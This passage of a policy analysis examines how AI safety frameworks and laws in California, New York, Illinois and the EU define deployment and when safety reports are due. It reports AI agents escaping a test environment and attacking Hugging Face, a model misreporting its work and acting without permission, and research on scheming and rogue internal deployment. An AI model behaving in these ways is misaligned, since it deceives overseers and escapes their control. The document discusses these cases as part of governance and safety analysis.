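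That gap became relevant in November 2026, when GPT-6.2 Astra became, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's first public model rated High for self-improvement. The gap made little practical difference because the model was also rated Critical in cybersecurity and needed stricter safeguards anyway. It would matter more for a model that was good at AI research but less good at hacking.

OpenAI's later documents give internal deployment more prominence. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment. Previews, paid tiers and restricted releases are not separate stages, so they would all fall under external deployment. Because the scheme counts internal use as deployment, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that "deploy" in the Seoul commitments refers only to outside customers.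 But the Hugging Face attack happened while OpenAI was testing a model, and a definition that starts at internal deployment could also miss a case like that.

### When do the companies have to report?

Google's framework is much more precise about testing than about publishing. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google aims to share relevant information with government authorities where that would help safety, and may also consider informing other organisations. The framework doesn't commit Google to publishing a report on each model or set a deadline for one. Google does promise reports on its frontier safety website, so this is a gap in the framework rather than a refusal to publish. Google published the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card 22 days after launch, which would not have broken any rule in version 3.1.

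The framework also would not have required Google to give UK AISI the model earlier. Google writes only that it "may engage" outsiders, including governments, where appropriate.

OpenAI has used three different phrases for its reporting duty. In the Preparedness Framework, it promises to publish information about its results "for major deployments", including the scope of its tests, the results in each field and the reasoning behind its decision, with redactions where necessary. The framework sets no date for publication. "Major" is also as vague as "significant" in the White House text, so a company could say that a launch to subscribers on its most expensive plan was not major.

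OpenAI's announcement of the same framework, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, is firmer. In it, the company promised to "continue to publish our Preparedness findings with each frontier model release", as it had done for several products. One of its examples was deep research, whose system card appeared 23 days after Pro subscribers got the tool. The promise is therefore weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI either thought the release happened when Plus subscribers got access or used "with" loosely.

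The third phrase is in the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to explain how it meets new legal requirements. OpenAI described its older Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. That framework covers harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars, while the newer one also covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

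The Governance Framework applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally "and in some cases internally", where the concern is that a model might get around human oversight. OpenAI evaluates these models before deployment and publishes details of its assessments in system cards or other reports "when a model launches". This is the closest that either company's framework comes to setting a deadline for publication. OpenAI does not define a launch, but ordinarily a product launches when the first subscribers can use it. A delay like the one for the deep research system card would be hard to defend under the new wording.

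OpenAI makes an important exception to the promise to evaluate before deployment. It considers many risks of harmful manipulation, such as campaigns to influence elections, better suited to monitoring after deployment than to testing beforehand. Google assesses manipulation before the first external deployment, though it calls its threshold exploratory. OpenAI has a point that a test can't easily show how a political campaign would use a model, but under its approach the public would be using the model before the main check on this risk began.

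OpenAI also promises to consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed or if a more capable model is due within a month. The second exception could leave an outdated report in place for a while if the new model is late.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a different test. The rule at issue in the dispute over Mythos Preview applied only when the company "publicly" deployed a model, which left it unclear whether the first partners' access counted. That access would be an external deployment under both Google's glossary and OpenAI's three stages.

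The companies read each other's frameworks but have not adopted a common meaning of deployment. OpenAI acknowledges that its internal reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's policy, and that Meta's framework helped inform its criteria for choosing which risks to track. The table shows which kinds of release each framework covers. "Not named" means that the framework does not mention that kind of release, and the rest of the entry gives the most natural reading of the text.

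| Company and rules | Term | Experimental | Paid tier | Restricted | Internal | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | "External deployment" | Not named, but covered if outsiders have access | Not named, but covered | Covered, though Google may waive the assessment if the release is small and private | High-risk uses covered for AI research and misalignment | Capability assessment of a new model, and approval of the remaining risk if it reaches a capability level. No date for a public report |
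| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "External deployment" and "large-scale internal deployment", both undefined | Not named, but covered as external | Not named, but covered as external | Covered, and vetting can count as a safeguard | Covered for some agents and for large-scale use of models with High cyber capability | Evaluations, then safeguards if the model reaches High. At Critical, safeguards during development. No date for a public report |
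| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | "Deployed externally" and "launches", both undefined | Not named, but covered as external | Not named, but covered as external | Not named, but covered as external | Covered in some cases, for risks to human oversight | Evaluations before deployment, except for many manipulation risks. Public reporting at launch |
| Anthropic, rule on risk discussions in force in April 2026 | "Publicly" deploy, undefined | Depends on whether access is public | Probably covered, since anyone can buy access | Unclear, though Anthropic applied the rule to Mythos Preview | Outside this rule | A published discussion of the risks when a significantly more capable model is publicly deployed |

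## What do the laws count as deployment?

Laws in California, New York and the EU now settle much of what the companies' frameworks leave open. California's SB 53 defines "deploy", and New York has copied the definition into a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act uses an older term from product law, "placing on the market". None of these laws exempts experimental versions or releases to paying subscribers, but they are less clear about releases to small groups of outside users. Only the American laws guarantee that the public can read a safety report on launch day.

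### California: one outside user is enough

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". The definition has no minimum number of users and doesn't mention price, so it covers a free preview, a $250 subscription and a release to ten vetted companies.

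The one exception is that a developer doesn't deploy a model by giving a third party access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This clearly covers outside experts a company hires to look for dangers before launch.

It is less clear whose purpose counts. If it is the developer's, a company could argue, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Pro, that an experimental release serves to collect feedback. But people who open a chatbot to plan a holiday or write code are using it, and the word "primary" makes it hard to pass off a service with millions of users as an evaluation. The act also requires a liberal reading that serves its purposes, which include giving the public "timely and accurate information". A court would probably reject the feedback argument if the release were open to the public.

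The act doesn't define "third party" either. It defines an "affiliate", a company under common control with the developer, but uses that term only to add up revenue. A developer that shares a model with a sister company could therefore argue that it hasn't deployed the model.

### What California requires by launch day

Under AGORA's text of the act, a developer has to publish a transparency report no later than the moment it deploys a new frontier model. The same deadline applies when it has substantially modified an older model and deploys the result. The voluntary promises to governments have no such deadline. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the model's release date, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. A "large frontier developer" must add summaries of four things:

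- its assessments of catastrophic risk
- the results
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part
- the other steps it took under its safety framework

A system card or model card that contains this information is enough. The company doesn't have to name its outside evaluators, but it can't go five months without saying whether it used any, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own framework, but it does not require any particular test. An earlier bill would have required safety testing of some models before release, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The transparency report under SB 53 summarises the assessments that the developer's framework called for, so if the framework exempts a release, the report might have no results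 to summarise. For example, Google may waive its capability assessment for a small private release, but SB 53 would still require a report if the customers were using the model for their own work.

The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning, regardless of how they rank against rivals. OpenAI's defence that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would therefore depend on how much computing OpenAI used to train it, which companies often don't disclose. The act defines a large frontier developer as one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

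California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Its list of definitions to review does not include "deploy". *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the act, identifies other open choices, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be.

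### Two releases that test the definition

Many of Anthropic's partners had been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks before the system card came out. Whether that access was "public" matters under Anthropic's own policy but not under SB 53. If Mythos Preview exceeded the computing threshold, as seems likely, a report was due when the first partner got the model for practical work. Anthropic could reply that the early access was mainly for evaluation, which is possible for the first days but hard to reconcile with weeks of practical work.

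A company may have good reasons to keep such a trial quiet. The act lets it redact a report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why. The act has no provision for publishing the whole report later.

Google upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026, and the test results followed within a week. If the upgrade ran on a new model, as Mowshowitz believed, SB 53 required the report on the first day (again assuming the model used enough computing power in training). If it ran on a version of Gemini 3 Pro, the report was required only if Google had "substantially modified" the model. The act doesn't define those words. Each large developer has to describe in its framework how it decides when a change is big enough to require a new report, so companies have considerable say over what counts as a new version, though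 not over what deployment means in California.

Filters raise a similar problem. OpenAI gives Daybreak Blue customers GPT-6 Astra with the same weights but fewer safeguards outside the model. This could substantially change the risk to the public without being a modification of the model.

### Internal use in California

A company's own use of a model is not deployment under SB 53, because no third party gets access. Large developers must still describe in their frameworks how they review risks before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and how they manage the risk that a model used internally might get around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from the state's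 public records law, so the public can't see them.

Developers also have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", whether or not they have released the model. They have 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most categories of incident require death, bodily injury or a catastrophe. The act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Late amendments to the bill limited some categories to events that actually cause harm, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

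The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents may not have qualified on those grounds. It better fits the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. That category excludes behaviour in a test designed to bring out such deception, but the exclusion would probably not apply because OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills.

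A large developer can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required report, makes a false or misleading statement about its safety work, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalty. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue must also publish a basic report, but the penalty clause doesn't apply to it. For the largest companies, $1 million is small compared with the income from launching sooner.

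### New York copies the definition and adds a filing

New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025, then negotiated an amendment that brought it closer to California's law, SB 53. The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines "deploy" as SB 53 does, with the same exception for developing or evaluating the model. The two laws also have the same computing and revenue thresholds and the same deadline for the transparency report.

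The laws differ mostly in the provisions around the definition. RAISE applies only to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. To do any of those things there, a large developer needs a current disclosure statement on file with a new state office. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the safety of its models. A company that trains a model in New York, or lets its staff there operate one, needs the statement even before any outsider has access.

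New York gives companies 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also notes. Companies can't set their own schedule for internal-use summaries unless the New York office agrees. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Before the amendment, it was $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The office can also make rules and may consider additional reporting requirements, so it could clear up some of the doubts that the shared definition leaves.

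Illinois' SB 315 likewise requires a transparency report before a developer deploys a new or substantially modified model, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Its timing differs in that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but large developers' framework and audit duties start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)). The yearly independent audit is the first that any American law requires of large AI developers (Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026)).

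### The EU asks when a model reached the market

The EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has no definition of "deployment". It does use the word "deployer", but for the person or organisation that uses an AI system in its work, which is almost the reverse of how AI companies talk. A developer's duties for a general-purpose model depend mainly on "placing on the market". Article 3 contains three related terms:

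- "Making available on the market" is supplying a system or model for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". It makes no difference whether the supply is "in return for payment or free of charge".
- "Placing on the market" is the first time that a company makes the system or model available in the EU.
- "Putting into service" is supplying an AI system for its first use by a customer, or for the company's own use. This term applies to systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot, and not to the models inside them.

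A free chatbot from a company that sells AI is commercial because it attracts customers and supports the paid product. Only the first supply counts, so if anyone in the EU could use an experimental version before the production launch, the company had already placed the model on the market.

Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market. A company that opens its experiment to everyone cannot rely on this exclusion, because the model is then on the market. The exclusion also does not cover testing "in real world conditions". However, the Act's detailed rules for such testing concern AI systems and do not fit well with a general-purpose model that has no single intended use.

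The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give examples of placing a model on the market, including offering it through an API, publishing it for download, and building it into a chatbot or mobile app. A company is therefore covered even if it keeps the weights on its own servers or offers the model only inside its own product.

Internal use can count too. Under the guidelines, a company places a model on the market if it uses the model for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens job applicants would be covered. One that helps engineers write code for the next model is a harder case, because the company could probably still build its products without it. That argument becomes less convincing as models do more of the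 work.

The guidelines also treat everything a developer builds from the same large initial training run as one model. A later version may therefore not count as newly placed on the market, even if it is much more capable than the first. Google uses nearly the same test for what counts as one model in its own framework.

An earlier deployment date can give a company more time to comply. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027. Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers on 1 August 2025, so if that release reached the EU, a broad reading of "placing on the market" would give Google the extra two years.

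### The Code of Practice allows a delay of 15 business days

The Act has additional rules for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which can happen during training.

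The Act doesn't set a date for a safety report, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in 2025. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company must carry out a full risk assessment before placing the model on the market. It must also give the Commission's AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report by the time the model is placed on the market. The company may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must give the company's reasons for going ahead and any material changes in the risks. The extension applies only to the full report, so the company must still complete the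 risk assessment before launch.

Fifteen business days is close to the delays that caused disputes in 2025. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro came 16 business days after the launch and lacked the results for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's card for deep research came 14 business days after European subscribers got the tool. Neither the Code nor these parts of the Act applied at the time.

If a company deliberately changes a model already on the market and the change calls for an updated report, it must finish updating the report before making the change available. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report. This rule covers some upgrades that would not count as a new model.

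The public may see none of this on launch day. Companies promise to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and the Code sets no deadline for it. California's law may be more useful to a European user who wants to read about a model's dangers before trying it.

The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a large company could be fined far more in Europe than in California. The Commission does not appear to have imposed any of these fines yet.

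### One model, three possible launches

Suppose a company with more than $500 million in revenue has signed the Code of Practice and has a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It could launch the model in California and the EU in any of these ways.

| First release | California, first day | EU, first day | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled experimental, open to all free users | Public transparency report, with summaries of risk assessments | Model Report to the AI Office, or an interim report if a delay is allowed | Whether collecting feedback can be the "primary purpose" of an open release in California |
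| Sold only to premium subscribers | The same | The same | Whether a paid mode of an existing model is new or substantially modified |
| Given to 50 testers | No transparency report if they are mainly evaluating the model. Otherwise the same as above | No Model Report if this is testing before the model reaches the market. Otherwise the same as above | Testers who also use the model for their own work |

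Labeling the model experimental changes nothing on the first day in California or the EU. In California, the company must state the model's release date in its report, so it would be awkward to claim that there had been no release. The company could avoid the EU's deadline by blocking European users, as long as it actually kept the model off the EU market. Companies already stagger launches this way. For example, OpenAI gave deep research to subscribers in the European Economic Area three days after it went on sale elsewhere.

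Premium subscribers get the same protection as free users, since neither law depends on price. It is less clear how the laws apply when the premium product is an existing model that runs for longer. In California, the company could argue that it has not modified the model. In the EU, the old Model Report would still apply, and the company would have to consider whether longer running times undermine the report's conclusions.

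Whether the laws count giving the model to the 50 testers as deployment depends on what the testers are doing. If they are biologists and security researchers hired by the company to probe the model, the company does not have to publish a transparency report in California. In the EU, their work would fall under the exclusion for testing before marketing. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general handbook on product rules, similarly says that handing over pre-production units for testing does not place a product on the market. If the 50 are banks using the model to search their own systems for flaws, the company has deployed it in California, and has very probably placed it on the EU market if any of the banks are in the EU.

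Many trials combine testing with ordinary use. A bank may report faults to the developer every week while relying on the model for daily work. California's word "primary" at least lets a court weigh one purpose against the other. The EU text has no equivalent, so a dispute there would be about whether the developer supplied the model as part of a commercial activity. Payment would be good evidence that it did, but free access would not prove that it didn't.

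If the company releases a model to testers, then to free users, and then to subscribers without changing it, its main report is due when free users get access, and no new one is needed for subscribers. From January 2027, New York will also require the disclosure statement, even when only testers have access, if the company develops or operates the model in the state.

### Does a company's framework mean what it says?

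The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned the wording of a framework rather than the date of a release. OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in February 2026. OpenAI said in the system card that this was its first launch treated as High in cybersecurity, a rating it applied as a precaution. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ties safeguards against misalignment to that rating. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had deployed the model without those safeguards. If so, OpenAI had broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

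OpenAI disputed this, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. The company called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the system card. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, though it admitted having no definitive way to measure it. Nathan Calvin of Encode replied that he did not find the framework ambiguous.

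Ambiguity in the framework's wording gives OpenAI only a limited defense under SB 53. The act excuses a misleading statement about compliance if it was reasonable and made in good faith, but it has no such exception for failing to follow the framework. If the explanation in the system card materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish the modified framework and a justification within 30 days. If the explanation only clarified what the framework already meant, no update was required, but the original wording has to support that meaning.

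The same problem could arise over deployment. The statutory definition determines when the transparency report is due, but not necessarily what a company means when it promises in its framework to do something before "external deployment" or "large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI defines neither phrase, so a court would have to infer the meaning from the rest of the framework. The Midas complaint suggests that a company would argue for a narrow meaning.

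California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty appears to have followed. The complaint remains an allegation.

### California's lawsuit is about testing before release

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face. He had opened an investigation in August and issued a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). According to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, this is the first state lawsuit over the cyberattacks. The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53.

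The models behind the attack were experimental versions that OpenAI was testing. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it releases to the public but omits or removes them during training and experiments, and that it missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped the test environment. OpenAI had not made these models available to anyone outside the company, so under SB 53 it had not deployed them and did not yet have to publish a transparency report.

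OpenAI's spokesperson said the lawsuit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards the company had produced since July. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. When he announced the subpoena, he had said that developers were responsible for preventing cyberattacks "either during model testing and development or once models are placed into service", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. If the court agrees, OpenAI could be liable for what a model does before anyone outside the company uses it.

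## When should testing and reporting happen relative to access?

California's lawsuit is about what OpenAI's models did before any customer had them. Most safety promises concern a later moment, and companies usually answer questions about them by saying that they tested the model "before release". That phrase can blur four separate dates:

- when the company finishes its own evaluations
- when outside testers get the model
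- when the first outside users get it for their own purposes
- when the company publishes the results

UK AISI got Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its public release on 25 March 2025, and nobody outside Google could read any test results until three weeks after that date. Google could still truthfully say that it had tested the model before release if it ran some of its own evaluations by then.

Companies announce the day customers get a model and usually date the report, but they seldom disclose when their evaluations ended or when outside testers started.

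### Which results can stop a release?

A test can stop a release only if the company has the results before it gives anyone access. In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its researchers found in internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in two ways (quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*). It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, at times turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. If OpenAI had learned this a month after the launch, customers might already have given the model access to their email and code.

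Late test results are still somewhat useful. A company that finds a danger after launch can take the model off its API, which ends misuse by customers, as METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* points out. (METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, published the piece in January 2025.) But withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already caused, and a company can't withdraw weights that people have downloaded.

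Publishing the results serves a different purpose from protecting users. OpenAI could have cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra without telling anyone, and users would have been just as safe. But when a company decides to go ahead, outsiders need the results to judge whether it should have. OpenAI accepted this in a September 2026 post about strange behaviour by its models, which said that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves", according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. It also admitted that it was disclosing such behaviour less often than it would like.

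Readers can influence the decision to launch a model, rather than just criticise it afterwards, only if the company publishes its test results first. OpenAI came close to this with GPT-6 Astra by announcing the model's Critical cyber rating two days before the first organisations got access. Two days isn't enough for anyone to repeat a test, but a government or a large customer could at least ask questions.

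Outside testers can partly make up for a late report if they can test the model before launch, have enough time to find problems, and are free to speak out if the company ignores what they find.

### How long did users wait for results?

The table counts from the day the first outsiders could use each model for their own purposes, whatever the company called the release.

| Release | First outside users | First published safety results | Delay |
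|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 (first card), 28 April 2025 (fuller results) | 22 days, 34 days |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 at the earliest | At least 42 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025 | 1 August 2025 | None |
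| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 (card), by 30 November 2025 (dangerous capabilities) | None, up to 12 days |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think upgrade | 12 February 2026 | By 19 February 2026 | At most 7 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Several weeks before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Several weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 1 September 2026 (mainly cybersecurity) | None, 2 days early |

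Whether a report is on time depends heavily on the starting date. OpenAI's report on deep research was on time if we count from when Plus subscribers got access, and Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview was on time if we count from the public announcement. Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about two months early if we count from June 2025, when Google declared the model finished. The fairest starting point is the first outside use, because that is when someone outside the company first needs the information.

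These nine releases aren't a fair sample, since several are in the table because people complained about them. TIME noted in August 2025 that GPT-5 and other recent OpenAI launches had same-day reports. The table also doesn't show how good each report was. Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro counts as a report even though it had no results for dangerous capabilities.

### Do the reasons for a late report hold up?

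Companies give two main reasons for publishing late, that the model is still changing and that evaluations take time.

Nearly every model now keeps changing while people use it. That is a good reason to update a report but not to withhold one, because people are using the current version. Once Google started publishing the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, it released three versions in just over three weeks, so keeping the card up to date was evidently manageable.

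The second reason can undermine a company's claim that it tested the model before release. If the results don't exist on launch day, the company hasn't finished testing, and the claim is at best partly true. Otherwise, only writing and checking remain. That work takes staff time, but Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, who signed the letter to Google, told TIME that he thought it came down to priorities. He asked how much of Google's huge investment in AI was going into public safety.

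Some studies, especially those by outside experts, take longer than a launch schedule allows. A company can still publish what it has at launch and list what is missing. Google did this with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, four months after arguing that the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro should wait. OpenAI made a similar change after launching deep research. Neither company has explained why its earlier product could not have had a card on launch day.

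A company may also have security reasons to withhold details, for example if a test revealed a weakness it hasn't fixed. That justifies cutting those details from the report, but not delaying the whole report.

In its April 2025 model card, Google also said it planned to publish its reports on dangerous capabilities "at regular cadences", which suggests a fixed schedule rather than one report per launch. This would save work if models improved slowly and steadily. But a model released just after one report wouldn't be covered until the next, and the dangerous models are likely to be the ones that improve suddenly.

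OpenAI took the opposite approach that month. It planned automated tests that could keep up with frequent updates, supplemented by deeper reviews, and intended to publish its reports alongside each launch, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. This risks letting the launch date determine how long testing lasts, because a company can publish its report on launch day by testing less.

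### How much time do outside testers get?

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023. Two years later they sometimes had less than a week, which one current tester called "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

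Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance", The Decoder reported. He is partly right, because a computer can put thousands of dangerous questions to a model overnight and score the answers, and OpenAI had far less of this automation when it tested GPT-4. But automation is much less help to a biologist judging whether the model's advice would work in a laboratory, or to a tester who doesn't yet know what to look for. Those are also the tests that outsiders are best placed to do. So the drop from six months to a few days overstates the loss of testing, but probably not the loss of outside scrutiny.

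Testers have had little power to insist on more time. In late 2025 METR wrote on its website that outside evaluators should have formal arrangements and guaranteed access before a company scales up or deploys a new frontier model. It had no such arrangement itself. It tested models without payment when companies invited it to, or waited until the models were public. The White House, Hiroshima and Seoul commitments don't give outside testers a minimum testing period either.

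Access improved in 2026, mostly for work that isn't tied to a launch. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes METR's pilot assessment, from 16 February to 16 March, of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. METR had access to each company's most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without anyone knowing. No outsider could have reached that conclusion by testing a model for a week just before its release, because it depends on what happens inside the company.

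On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people who run them, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, with access to unreleased models, intermediate versions from training, and the researchers who can explain them. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success).

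Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, also cover what it may publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but can't request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't use what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

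Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Sam Altman's promise in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. The agreements are still a large improvement on giving evaluators a few days with a nearly finished product. Whether they make releases safer depends on whether OpenAI will hold back a model until its assessors finish.

### Testing again after the model changes

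METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares three company policies, in which evaluations typically take place during training, before deployment and after deployment. One reason to repeat them is that the model people are using may differ from the one the company tested earlier.

A company rarely restarts testing from scratch for the finished version of a model, because that version usually shares most of its training with the preview. The company can run quick automated tests to see what has changed, then repeat the slow tests in areas where the preview came close to a threshold and assume that the other results still apply. Google did roughly this with the May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeating only some of the cyber tests. OpenAI revises its reports if later training changes a model's capabilities or if connecting it to new tools increases the risk, according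 to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*.

How far a company can trust old results depends on what it is testing. If a model was nowhere near being able to help with a biological weapon, a few more weeks of training on spreadsheets won't change that. A model's behaviour is less predictable. GPT-6.1 Astra came only weeks after GPT-6 Astra and was more deceptive, which OpenAI would have missed if it had assumed the old results still held. So it makes sense to repeat the tests of honesty and obedience for every version, even when the company reuses the capability results. The company should also retest its safeguards whenever it changes them.

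### The case for testing before internal use

All the dates so far are based on the assumption that danger begins when someone outside the company gets the model. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025), argues that it begins earlier, when the company's own staff start using the model.

Their argument starts from the fact that the most advanced systems exist inside the companies first, and some may never be released. A company that uses its best model to speed up its own research gains a lead over its rivals, and it may prefer keeping that lead to selling the model. The internal version may also have fewer safeguards and more permissions than any customer's version, and staff may use it to build the next model.

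Stix and colleagues worry most that such a model might be "scheming", meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. It could use its role in research to gain resources and escape detection, and an evaluation just before release would come too late. They also fear that a company could build up enormous power through AI research that outsiders can't see. To reduce these risks, they want companies to test for scheming before internal use, limit which employees can use the most advanced systems, and set up bodies to oversee those decisions. They compare AI with pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where the rules cover handling and research as well as sale.

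METR had made a similar case three months earlier, with more emphasis on the risk of people stealing the weights or employees misusing the model. Testing before public release does nothing about these risks if the model has already been in use internally for months. METR still considers that testing necessary, but thinks companies should test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before "widespread internal usage".

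When a public product causes problems, users complain and the company often fixes it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use, which is hidden from the public, lacks this outside pressure, yet most legal duties start only when a company releases a system.

Neither group demands a public report at this stage. Stix and colleagues propose that companies write a system card before internal deployment and share it with cleared employees and government agencies. METR wants companies to publish their policies for internal models but accepts that they may have to keep some capabilities secret for a while. That seems right, because the public needs to know that somebody independent is checking, but a detailed description of an unreleased model could help rivals and thieves more than it helps anyone else.

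### Can a company test a model without using it?

A rule against any use of a model before testing would be impossible to follow, because nobody can test a model without running it. Testers often have to remove its safeguards and give it tools. Ordinary work by employees also reveals faults that planned tests don't.

A company can avoid the circle by separating tests in a sealed environment from practical work. OpenAI now keeps models in isolated environments during research, lets employees use them for practical work only after a safety review, and requires another review before outsiders get access. METR's word "widespread" similarly leaves room for a small team to try the model first. Practical work is riskier than sealed testing because the model can reach more of the internet, the company's code and its Slack messages, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains in its account of OpenAI's policy.

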